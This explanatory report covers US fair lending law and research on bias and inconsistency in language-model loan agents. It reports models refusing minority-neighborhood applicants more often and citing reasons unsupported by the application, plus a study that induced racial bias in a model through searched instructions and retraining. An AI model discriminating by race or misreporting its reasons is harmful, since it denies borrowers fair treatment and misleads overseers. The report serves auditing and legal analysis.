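According to the National Consumer Law Center, every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination. Not all of these laws cover unequal effects, but state courts don't have to follow the CFPB's reading of ECOA when they interpret them. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may violate the state's fair lending law. In May 2026, Maryland added protections against policies with discriminatory effects to its fair housing law.

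New Jersey has a rule on disparate impact under its Law Against Discrimination, which covers lending as well as housing and employment. The Mortgage Bankers Association challenged the rule in September 2026. The rule may matter most for car loans, credit cards and personal loans, because mortgage lenders in New Jersey already face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

Fourteen attorneys general have also issued guidance on disparate impact. The guidance can't create a claim that a state's law doesn't provide, but it is a warning to lenders that a state may investigate practices the CFPB no longer would.

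In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used AI to assess borrowers. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

An applicant's college is a neutral fact, and Earnest could have had an ordinary business reason to consider it. Under the CFPB's new wording, using it would violate ECOA only if Earnest had meant it as a proxy for a protected trait. The Massachusetts case also relied on the state's consumer protection law, which the CFPB can't amend.

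The case settled, so no court ruled on the state's theory, and it concerned underwriting models rather than a conversational agent. But an agent that asks applicants where they studied and then judges how stable their careers will probably be could produce the same pattern. The pattern would be harder to detect because the college would be one remark in a long conversation rather than a labeled variable in a model.

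### Negotiated prices and the car loan cases

The closest precedents for an agent that bargains over interest rates come from car dealerships. When a dealer arranges a loan, the lender sets a minimum rate based on the buyer's credit. Many lenders have let dealers add a markup and keep part of the extra interest. The policy is neutral, but dealers can charge some customers a larger markup than others.

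In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department settled with the car lender Ally for $98 million. They alleged that more than 235,000 minority borrowers had paid higher markups than white borrowers for reasons unrelated to their creditworthiness. For Black borrowers, the average difference was about 0.29 percentage points. The agencies held Ally responsible because it had allowed the markups and given dealers an incentive to charge them, even though its staff hadn't negotiated with the buyers.

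A lender that lets its agent negotiate between 10.5% and 12% has a similar policy. If one group paid 11.4% on average and another 11.1%, each borrower in the first group would pay about $135 more on a five-year, $15,000 loan. Few borrowers would notice, but the difference would total $2.7 million across 20,000 such loans. The lender would find it harder than Ally did to blame someone else, because the agent is the lender's own tool and not an independent dealer.

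In the car loan cases, the agencies estimated buyers' race from surnames and addresses because lenders generally may not ask for it, and critics argued that this exaggerated the gaps. In 2018, Congress overturned a CFPB bulletin on dealer markups. This didn't amend ECOA, but it showed how much opposition the agency's approach had attracted. During the 2026 rulemaking, an industry commenter still cited the CFPB's allegations against car lenders as an abuse of disparate impact.

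Under the new Regulation B, a borrower or regulator would have to show that the lender's agent treated people differently because of a protected characteristic, for example by responding to their names or accents. Showing that the lender had given the agent discretion and that one group paid more would not be enough. The CFPB's rule doesn't amend the Federal Reserve's separate version of Regulation B, which applies to most car dealers, so a dealer and the lender that buys its loans could be subject to different wording for the same sale.

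The car loan settlements also offer a precedent for narrowing the range within which an agent may bargain, a remedy that doesn't depend on whether ECOA prohibits unequal effects. In 2015, American Honda Finance agreed to limit dealers' markups to 1.25 percentage points on loans of up to five years.

### Which claim is available where

| Type of loan and law | Disparate treatment, including deliberate proxies | Unequal effects without intention |
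|---|---|---|
| Car loan, credit card or personal loan, under federal law | Yes, under ECOA | Not according to the CFPB, but a court could disagree |
| Home loan, under federal law: race, color, religion, national origin or sex | Yes, under ECOA and the Fair Housing Act | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
| Home loan, under federal law: disability or family status | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
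| Home loan, under federal law: age, marital status or public assistance | Yes, under ECOA | Not according to the CFPB, but a court could disagree |
| Loans covered by New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination | Yes | Yes, under the state's rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has challenged |
| Consumer loans in Massachusetts | Yes | The attorney general has pursued such a case, but it ended in a settlement |
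| Consumer loans in other states | Usually, under state law as well as ECOA | Depends on the state's statutes and court decisions |

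## What tests show about unequal treatment by language models

A borrower who brings any of these claims needs evidence of how the lender's agent treats other people, but she has seen only her own conversation. Researchers can get such evidence by giving a language model the same loan application twice with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name. If the model approves one version and refuses the other, that detail made the difference. Several of the research teams set their models to give the least random answers, so that chance wouldn't explain a gap.

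### The gap among human lenders

In 2023, American lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase mortgages and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to government data that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Most of this difference reflects credit scores, debts and other risks. When Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used confidential data to account for such factors in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024), a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained. Risks they couldn't observe directly explained at least part of that gap.

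*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same loan officer, but paid almost the same for the loans they got. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gap in access was smaller and the gap in cost was slightly larger. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) cites estimates of 0.065 and about 0.005 percentage points for the racial gap in mortgage rates after allowing for risk.

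These figures are only a rough benchmark for language models. They cover all kinds of real applicants, while many of the tests below use weak or invented applications, where a small influence can change the answer.

### One application in two neighborhoods

The largest test on real mortgage applications is the November 2026 study by Agarwal and colleagues. They started with applications that lenders in five states had refused in 2023, all from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They then wrote a second version of each application, placing the applicant in a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. The applicant's income, debts, loan amount and down payment stayed the same. The researchers gave the models the share of minority residents in each neighborhood, but not the applicant's race.

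This produced 8,373 pairs. The researchers ran both versions through four models, with four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

Without any instruction about fairness, Llama 3.1 8B refused applications from minority neighborhoods more often than the same applications from white neighborhoods, for every group in every state. The gap averaged 12.0 percentage points. It was largest for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where the model refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications when the neighborhood was changed to a white one. The average gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama trained further on financial text, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B.

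Three of the four models therefore look much worse than human lenders, but the design probably enlarged the gaps. Real lenders had turned down every applicant. The models were given only eight facts about each application, two of them about the neighborhood, and no credit score, savings or employment history. The researchers acknowledge that a model with so little information may give the neighborhood more weight than it otherwise would.

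The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the stored numbers that determine a model's output), and a lender would more likely choose a larger one. The researchers used the same chat format for every model instead of the format each was trained on. No human reviewed the decisions, though someone at a lender might.

### More reasons, and vaguer ones

Mistral's refusal rates were nearly equal, but its explanations differed. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighborhood in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the version set in a white neighborhood. It chose "Other" for 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the white-neighborhood ones.

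An applicant who receives more reasons may think she has more to fix before she can reapply. The reason "Other" gives her nothing to fix or dispute, and a lender that sent it without further detail would probably violate Regulation B's requirement to give specific reasons.

Some of the extra reasons had no basis in the application. Llama 3.1 cited collateral more often for minority neighborhoods, although the size of the loan relative to the home's value was the same. The finance-trained model cited credit history in 52.6% of refusals for Black neighborhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of the matching refusals, although it was given no credit history.

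Human lenders also choose "Other" more often and collateral less often for applicants of color than for comparable white applicants, according to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite. The difference on collateral suggests that the models weren't simply copying lenders. A lender that compared only approval rates would have cleared Mistral and missed these differences.

### How much depends on the cue

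Tests of this kind began in 2024 with *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, in which Bowen, Stein and colleagues labeled each of 1,000 real mortgage applications as coming from a Black or a white applicant and varied the credit score. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the most advanced models, approved applicants labeled Black less often and suggested higher interest rates for them. Labeling an applicant Black reduced approvals about as much as lowering the credit score by 120 points. All eight models tested suggested higher rates for Black applicants, and the gaps in GPT-4 Turbo's answers were larger for riskier loans.

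A lender would rarely tell its agent an applicant's race, so the researchers also tried names and cities that suggest it. Cook and Kazinnik compared graduates of Howard University, which is historically Black, with graduates of Brigham Young University, which has very few Black students. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

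| Study | What suggested race | Gap in approvals or refusals, in percentage points | Gap in interest rates, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | The application stated it | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | City | Not significant | 0.06 |
| Cook and Kazinnik, five open models | The application stated it | – | 0.05 to 0.32 |
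| Cook and Kazinnik, five open models | University | – | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, four open models | Share of minority residents | 0.6 to 12.0 | – |
| Tripathy and Buckmann, Gemma 3 12B | Name | 0.1, not significant | – |

Names and cities affected GPT-4 Turbo much less than a stated race did, but even a name could be expensive for a borrower. On a mortgage of $334,000 at about 5%, an extra 0.10 percentage points of interest costs roughly $7,400 over thirty years.

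A model's measured bias can also vary from test to test. Llama 3.1 8B had an average gap of 12 points when Agarwal and colleagues varied the neighborhood. Tripathy and Buckmann tested the same model with names and found no gap, perhaps because their applications included credit scores, which may have left less room for other cues. A lender therefore needs to test its own agent with the information it will receive, rather than rely on someone else's test of the model it bought.

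Even an agent's persona can affect the rates it quotes. When Cook and Kazinnik told one model it was a white loan officer, it quoted Black applicants rates 0.14 points higher than white applicants. When they told it it was a Black loan officer, the gap fell to 0.07 points. They tested this on only one small model from 2024, but lenders do give their agents names and personalities.

Characteristics other than race are also worth testing. GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate was 1.6 percentage points lower for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds, and the interest rates it suggested were 0.17 percentage points higher. Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women.

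### Whether telling a model to be fair helps

Bowen and colleagues also tried adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" to their questions. GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in approvals disappeared, and its gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law, including ECOA, worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap.

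Agarwal and colleagues got much less encouraging results from three such instructions. The table shows the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points:

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Finance-trained Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Comply with ECOA | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Ignore the neighborhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Act as a fair lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

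Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighborhood halved its gap, but the other instructions had little effect or made things worse. They also made the explanations vaguer. Under the ECOA instruction, Qwen gave fewer reasons for refusals in Black neighborhoods in Illinois than for the matching refusals, and it chose "Other" for 68.1% of the refusals in Black neighborhoods, compared with 41.7% of the matching ones.

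The two studies don't directly contradict each other. GPT-4 Turbo was a much more capable model, and a line stating the applicant's race may be easier to ignore than a neighborhood. The mismatched chat format could also have weakened the instructions in the later study. Still, a one-sentence instruction now looks unlikely to solve the problem. A lender can include one as long as it measures the agent's decisions and reasons with and without the instruction.

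The evidence is stronger for withholding race from the model. In January, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) presented the latest version of the 2024 study, which included 1,000 real loans with known credit scores and borrowers. After they adjusted for credit score, debt and loan size relative to the home's value, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers when it was given their race. Without that information, the difference was 0.06 points, which was not statistically significant and was close to the 0.03-point difference in the real lenders' rates.

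That remedy works better for a form than for a phone call, because a lender can delete a "race" field, but a caller's name, address and way of speaking may all suggest their race.

Cook and Kazinnik adjusted the models' internal calculations to counteract the effect of race. This reduced the gap in loan terms by a third on average, and by up to 70%. The method requires access to those calculations, so a lender that rents a closed model over the internet can't use it.

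### Fair answers from a model that still tracks race

Tripathy and Buckmann examined the internal workings of Google's Gemma 3 12B, a model whose answers showed little sign of racial bias. It approved 27.3% of the applications with typically white names and 27.1% of those with typically Black names. Only 22 of the 1,500 pairs of applications got different answers, and these favored each group about equally often.

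The model's internal calculations for the two names nevertheless grew further apart at each stage until the end, when they came back together. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers averaged it and added the result to the calculations for 32 white-named applicants whom the model had approved. At the strongest setting, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Subtracting it from the calculations for Black-named applicants whom the model had refused rarely got them approved. Differences between two names from the same racial group had much less effect.

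The experiment shows that Gemma still carries information about race that could affect its decisions if something disturbed the balance. It doesn't show that Gemma treats Black borrowers worse, because the strongest setting multiplied the average difference by forty, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary application.

Fairly ordinary changes might be enough to make a model biased. The researchers had a second model search for new instructions, and it found some that never mentioned race but made Gemma approve far fewer applicants with Black-sounding names. Retraining a tiny part of the model had a similar effect. The researchers were trying to create bias, which a lender presumably wouldn't do, but lenders do rewrite their agents' instructions and retrain models on their own data. A lender should repeat its tests after each such change, because a model that passed earlier may no longer pass.

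### Newer models and groups of models

The closest thing to a credit test on models from 2026 is an appendix to a hiring study, *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated a lending committee in which several AI agents, including a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower advocate, discussed each application. They ran 24,000 cases using models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. The main hiring study used small, inexpensive versions such as GPT-5.4-mini.

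Approval rates for majority and minority applicants differed by at most 3.7 percentage points, and neither group consistently had the higher rate. The agents asked for further investigation more often for minority applicants, by up to 3.2 points. These are raw differences, and the researchers didn't test whether chance could explain them.

A layoff in the applicant's history had a larger effect, lowering approvals by up to 7.9 points and increasing requests for investigation by up to 14.3. Lenders may have good reasons to consider a layoff, but maternity leave can also interrupt income, so a lender should check whether its agent reacts to both in the same way.

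Hiring tests also suggest that newer models discriminate less against Black applicants, at least when race is inferred from a résumé. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favored white candidates by 2.1 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap, and several recent models slightly favored Black candidates, by up to 1.6 points (GLM-5.1). If models favored Black applicants in lending, that would still be a problem, because ECOA forbids discrimination against any race. No published credit test appears to cover the most capable models of late 2026, so the size and direction of the current gaps are unclear.

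Lenders may also combine several models, such as one that talks to the borrower and another that checks documents. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues had groups of three models debate whether people in a German bank's records were good credit risks, then compared each group's accuracy for men and women. The typical group's accuracy gap was about 8% smaller than that of one of its members alone, but in one comparison out of twenty, the group's gap was at least 45% larger. Testing each model separately would not have revealed this, so a lender needs to test the complete system.

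### The same facts in different words

Borrowers talking to a conversational agent describe themselves in their own words rather than in a form's fixed layout. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested whether the presentation matters, using loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They gave ten open models the same facts in several formats, from labeled lists to full sentences about, for example, a 32-year-old woman who wants a four-year loan for her education.

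The format affected both the models' accuracy and the gap between men and women, and no format was best in every case. With the standard labeled list, none of the ten models predicted outcomes better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method that lenders have used for decades. This is a good reason to leave the decision to a conventional engine, though all ten models are now old.

The gender gaps in this study are less reliable than its accuracy results. In the American data, one model's approval rates for creditworthy men and women differed by 17 percentage points, compared with 1 point for logistic regression. But the test included only about 290 people, so even random guessing produced a gap of 35 points.

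The researchers wrote all the formats themselves, so the study doesn't show what happens when one borrower speaks formally and another uses slang or a regional dialect.

### Bargaining and advice on price

In the most recent large test of advice on price, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*) asked four models what salary a job candidate should aim for. The candidates had identical qualifications, but some had women's names and others men's. Across 80,000 queries, all four models recommended higher targets for men. The average difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594. The effects ranged from very small to medium (0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations).

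When suggesting priorities, the models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although no candidate had expressed a preference. A loan agent with the same bias might stress low monthly payments to women and a low total cost to men. Each conversation would sound helpful, but the women could end up with longer, more expensive loans.

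An earlier study, *What's in a Name?* (2024), asked a model for advice, including how much to offer in a purchase. The model suggested different amounts depending on whether the name in the question sounded Black or white, or male or female. These differences almost disappeared when the question included a number as a starting point. This suggests that an agent might treat borrowers more equally if a decision engine supplied a specific rate before the agent discussed price.

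None of these experiments involved consumer loans. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a language model bargains over a loan with borrowers who differ only in their names, dialects or wording. This gap is serious because several suppliers already offer agents that negotiate repayments. The studies of pay and purchases also differ from lending because the model advised the person who was negotiating, whereas a credit agent works for the lender, which may have told it to protect the profit on each loan.

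### What a test proves in law

The mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues shows how four models responded to a particular set of questions. It doesn't show that any lender used those models or asked those questions, or that any borrower lost a loan as a result. Even if a lender used one of the four models, a borrower couldn't win a case against it with the study alone, because the lender's instructions and data could produce different results.

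A paired test on the lender's own agent would be much stronger evidence. If the agent repeatedly offered worse terms to applicants with Black-sounding names when nothing else differed, the results would be hard to explain without race. That would support a claim of disparate treatment, although the lender could still argue that software can't intend anything.

If the pairs differed only in a neutral fact, such as the applicant's university, the result would prove less. The CFPB's 2026 rule requires proof of the lender's intent, which a test of the software can't supply. But if the lender ran the test, saw a large gap and used the agent anyway, the test can show what the lender knew. For home loans, the same gap could also support a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act.

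A lender that found no difference in outcomes between applicants with Black and white names would have useful evidence in its favor, but only about names. The models that treated names equally might still respond differently to a neighborhood, an accent or a remark about maternity leave.

Outsiders may find an agent easier to test than a loan officer. A civil rights group could open hundreds of matched chats and ask about rates under different names, without submitting a false application. It would need many chats for each name, because a lender's agent may not run on the stable settings that researchers use, so two answers could differ by chance.

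## Whether answers that vary can satisfy equal treatment

A credit agent may approve a woman's application and an hour later refuse an identical one from a man, even though his sex played no part in the decision. To him, this looks just like discrimination. ECOA treats chance and bias very differently, so the lender needs to be able to prove why its agent's answers vary.

### Why identical applications get different answers

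A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and software then picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. If the model gives "approve" a probability of 60% and "decline" 40%, software that picks according to those probabilities will approve about six times in ten. At a temperature of zero, it should pick "approve" every time.

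In practice, answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because computers round as they calculate and the order of the steps affects the rounding. A computer that kept only three digits would add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right and get 1.00, because each small number would be rounded away. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 1.01. Suppliers process many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the model's calculations, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). A borrower's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

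These differences are tiny, so they rarely matter when the model strongly favors one option. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. But a model bases each new word on the words before it, so one different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

Answers can also vary with an applicant's wording. "I drive for a delivery app" and "I'm a self-employed courier" are different inputs, and even a perfectly repeatable model could treat them differently. The model may change too. Some suppliers let customers request the "latest" version, which means the supplier can replace the model without the lender changing anything. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used such a label. Its main runs didn't record which version had answered, so it had to rely on a separate check from the same day.

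### How often decisions change

In the test closest to lending, Han (*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, 2026) ran 32 invented financial cases, including credit applications, through several models. Claude Opus 5 departed from its usual answer in one of 960 runs, when it sent a clear credit approval for further review, citing a single missed payment. Because that reason was defensible, such a change would be hard to notice.

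Answers have varied more on other tasks. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues had two GPT-6 models assess the same 572 CVs seven times. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared two identical runs in which GPT-5.4 selected studies for a research review.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, used consumers' complaints to the CFPB about financial companies to test the effect of wording. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social status. Each model then chose no action, a non-monetary remedy or a payment for each of its own rewrites.

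| System | Task | What changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Assessing CVs | Nothing | 5.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Assessing CVs | Nothing | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Selecting studies | Nothing | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Financial cases | Nothing | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Paying complainants | The wording | 3.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Paying complainants | The wording | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus | Financial cases | The model's release | 9.4% |
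| A conventional credit model | Home equity applications | Retraining on more data | 1.2% |

The researchers counted changes in different ways, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale. The 9.4% figure means that three of 32 cases changed between the first and third of four Claude Opus releases.

Overall totals can hide most of this variation. The two GPT-5.4 runs kept 493 and 509 of 1,131 records, a difference of only 16, but their results differed on 94 records. A lender that monitored only its approval rate could miss a similar problem.

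Some of Priest's rewrites changed the facts as well as the style. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites and flagged important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. Leaving out the flagged rewrites barely reduced GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency, so wording alone probably accounts for most of it. Even at a temperature of zero, GPT-4o-mini chose a different remedy for 2.8% of the texts that Priest later resubmitted unchanged.

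Splitting the work among several agents can make the answers less stable. Han gave 32 real applications for home equity credit lines to a small Llama model. When one agent decided, an average of 86% of runs matched the usual answer for that application. When ten agents passed reports to each other, the average was 62%.

### What the fixes cost

Setting the temperature to zero is the simplest fix, but several leading models no longer allow it. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, the GPT-6 models accept only the default temperature when they use reasoning. Han found that Claude Opus 5 rejects a temperature of zero. If the supplier allows it, a lender can also use the same seed each time, the number that starts the random choices, but this doesn't prevent the rounding differences.

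Special software can make a model give exactly the same answer to the same input, whatever other requests are in the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that this is "not without cost", which usually means slower answers. The lender or its supplier must also control how the model runs. These measures don't help when two borrowers describe the same facts differently.

A lender could deal with differences in wording by having a model rewrite every applicant's account in one plain style before the decision. In Priest's test, this removed about nine-tenths of the gaps that GPT-4o-mini showed between writing styles suggesting different levels of education and social status. It did not clearly make individual decisions more stable, perhaps because each rewrite was a new wording. In Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of text, rewriting reversed two of the gaps.

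*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes training models to give the same information however a customer phrases the question. That would suit loan disclosures, but a lender that uses a supplier's closed model may not be able to retrain it this way.

A lender needs to check whether its agent can distinguish good applications from bad ones as well as whether its answers are consistent, because a consistent agent can still be useless. In Han's tests, the small Llama model at a temperature of zero gave exactly the same output on repeated runs, but it approved all 32 applications, including 12 that a conventional credit model had refused.

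### What ECOA says about consistency

ECOA has no general rule that identical applicants must get identical outcomes. The Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), defines discrimination as treating an applicant "less favorably than other applicants". That definition alone would cover a random refusal, but the regulation forbids such treatment only on a prohibited basis.

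Regulation B sometimes requires individual judgment. Under the CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, a lender that wants to discount part-time income must consider the applicant's actual circumstances, not statistics about similar people. Two applicants with the same part-time earnings may therefore lawfully get different answers if one has a steadier job.

Inconsistent answers matter mainly as evidence of disparate treatment. The commentary's examples of such treatment include asking a minority applicant for more documents than a similar white applicant, and giving men more comprehensive information than similar women. An agent could do either without anyone at the lender noticing, for instance by describing three loans to one caller and only one to the next. If similar applicants from different groups are treated differently, the lender needs a legitimate reason that is not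 a pretext.

The commentary also weakens the argument that a lender isn't liable because software can't intend anything. Disparate treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate", and this wording remains in the version in force since July 21, 2026. The CFPB now requires intent for proxies, such as an applicant's university, but that doesn't change this rule for sex or race.

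### Whether a language model is a scoring system

Regulation B divides methods of judging applicants into two classes. One is the "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound, credit scoring system", or validated system. Everything else is "judgmental", including a credit score that fails the test. The Federal Reserve (2010) summarized the four conditions for a validated system:

- It uses data comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable period.
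- Its purpose is to assess credit risk for legitimate business reasons, such as reducing losses.
- Its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender periodically validates it again by the same standards.

A general-purpose language model fails the first condition because it learned mostly from ordinary text, not from records of who repaid. A model that a lender trained on its own past loans and tested for accuracy would have a stronger case. But a scoring system must also evaluate applicants "mechanically, based on key attributes", and an agent that reads a whole conversation doesn't obviously do that. The definition doesn't expressly require the same output every time, but a lender would find it hard to call a system mechanical if it gave different answers to the same application.

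Model updates also complicate validation. The commentary doesn't set a timetable for revalidation, but the lender must revalidate the system on its own data often enough to show that it still predicts risk. If a supplier replaces the model, the earlier validation applies to a system the lender no longer uses. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework also mentions continuously updated models as a reason to adapt validation.

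A language model that makes credit decisions is therefore almost certainly a judgmental system, but this doesn't make it unlawful. The CFPB's examiner manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), says that Regulation B "neither requires nor endorses any particular method of credit analysis".

Whether a system is validated or judgmental matters most for age. If a validated system gives points for age, applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many as the most favored younger group. In a judgmental system, a lender may consider age only to assess something else, such as whether an applicant's income after retirement will cover the payments until the loan ends. Either kind of system may favor applicants aged 62 or over. Researchers found that GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds at a lower rate, which would be a problem in both kinds.

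If an agent gathers facts and a validated engine scores them, the engine still counts as a validated scoring system, but the lender must apply the age rules for judgmental systems to whatever the agent adds. A model's stated reasoning might mention only a 71-year-old applicant's retirement income even if her age itself lowered the result. To check for this, the lender should run her application again with a different age and the same income.

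### The arithmetic of a borderline application

An agent might approve a borderline application with probability 0.6, no matter who submits it. If two people submit identical copies, there is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the agent approves the first and refuses the second, and the same chance of the reverse, so they get different outcomes 48% of the time. If one is a man and the other a woman, neither sex is worse off on average, but nearly half of such pairs would look like discrimination against one of the applicants.

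Most applications are probably less uncertain than this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a test of Jev in which verdicts changed only in cases where the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. If one application in ten had an approval probability of 0.6 and the rest always got the same answer, two identical applications would get different answers 4.8% of the time. That is close to some of the rates in the table of test results.

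Running the model several times and taking a majority vote helps little. If each run has a 0.6 probability of approval, the two identical applicants would still get different outcomes 43% of the time with five runs. Reducing this to 4% would take about 100 runs. A lender could instead use five runs to find unstable cases, and send any application with mixed answers to a decision engine or an employee. At the same approval probability, an application would produce mixed answers 91% of the time.

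Variation also makes it harder to find a real gap between groups. Suppose the agent approves 60% of men and 57% of women with comparable applications. The lender wants an 80% chance of detecting that gap, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of applications it needs from each group is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,200

A small lender might take years to receive that many, and it would need more if the men and women also differed in income or debts.

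Running each application twice usually requires far fewer files. The lender submits each file once with a man's name and once with a woman's, so income and debts can't explain a difference. Files that get the same answer both times add no noise. If the agent favored the man's version in 4.5% of pairs and the woman's in 1.5%, the gap would still be three points, but the answers would differ in only 6% of pairs. The calculation becomes 7.84 × 0.06 ÷ 0.03², or about 520 files.

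The reduction in sample size depends on most files being clear-cut. If every file had an approval probability near 0.6, the two answers would differ in about 48% of pairs, and the lender would again need about 4,200 files. Replaying each file ten times under each name would reduce that number to about 420. The lender can't do this with its past decisions, because each real applicant received only one.

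### Whether chance is a defense

A lender might admit that its agent is inconsistent but argue that inconsistency isn't discrimination. This is a strong argument on the wording of ECOA, because chance is not a prohibited basis. Loan officers also vary. At the British lender that assigned applicants to examiners roughly at random, some examiners approved loans more readily than others, so an applicant's result depended partly on which examiner got her file. That kind of variation does not by itself violate ECOA.

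The lender still has to give a refused applicant true reasons. An agent might approve her file in 60 runs out of 100 and refuse it in the rest. Her high card balances are in the file every time, so they explain why her application was borderline but not why a given run ended in refusal. The lender could probably comply by listing the balances, since they counted against her and Regulation B doesn't require it to explain how. But she would have no way of knowing that she might have been approved if she had tried again.

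A more serious objection is that variation can hide discrimination. Ul Haq and colleagues changed the names or stated backgrounds on CVs that GPT-6 Luna had ranked in the top five for a job. Depending on the change, between 24.5% and 50% of those candidates dropped out of the top five. But even when the researchers reran unchanged CVs, an average of 29.6% of the usual top five dropped out in each run. They found no statistically significant bias in the GPT-6 models' scores, but warned that this didn't prove there was none. In Jev, whose scores hardly varied, they could detect effects of less than half a point out of 100.

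An unstable agent can therefore look fairer than a stable one because its bias is harder to measure. Conversely, ordinary inconsistency can look like bias, as Priest's study shows. In the main test, the average differences between writing styles were all below half a percentage point, even though individual complaints often got different answers. Styles that suggested an older, better-educated or wealthier writer did slightly better. Of these characteristics, only age is on ECOA's list.

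A lender's defense that a difference arose by chance should succeed only if the lender can support it with tests. If a woman complains that the agent refused her but approved a man with the same finances, the lender could run each application 200 times. If the agent approved both about 60% of the time, chance would be a believable explanation. If it approved his 70% of the time and hers 50%, and the gap remained when the lender changed only the names, the agent would be discriminating, even though it would still approve many women and chance would affect which ones it refused.

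Outsiders can use similar reasoning without access to the model. If the man and the woman got different answers in each of ten matched pairs of test applicants, and the man got the better answer every time, chance alone would produce that result about once in a thousand such tests.

Even variation that favors no group may be unfair. Priest cites an argument by Creel and Hellman that arbitrary decisions are a moral concern in themselves when one system makes them at scale. A borrower refused arbitrarily by one loan officer could try another lender, but that may help less if many lenders use the same model. ECOA doesn't address this kind of arbitrariness, so a borrower who objected would need to find a different law.

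### What records can restore

CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a lender to keep, for 25 months, the application, any other written or recorded information it used to evaluate the application, the notice, the reasons for a refusal and any written complaint of discrimination from the applicant. If the lender learns that it is under investigation or an applicant sues, it must keep the records until the matter ends. Since applicants generally have five years to sue, a lender that deleted everything after 25 months might lack the evidence to defend itself.

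The commentary includes an exception that suits decision engines. A lender that enters items from a written application into a computer and decides "mechanically, based only on the items" can keep just those items. It can reproduce the result by running the same entries through the same engine. Applying this exception to an agent that reads a conversation would be risky, because a summary such as "income: $3,600" leaves out most of what the agent used. The lender also can't count on regenerating the agent's words later, so it needs to save them at the time.

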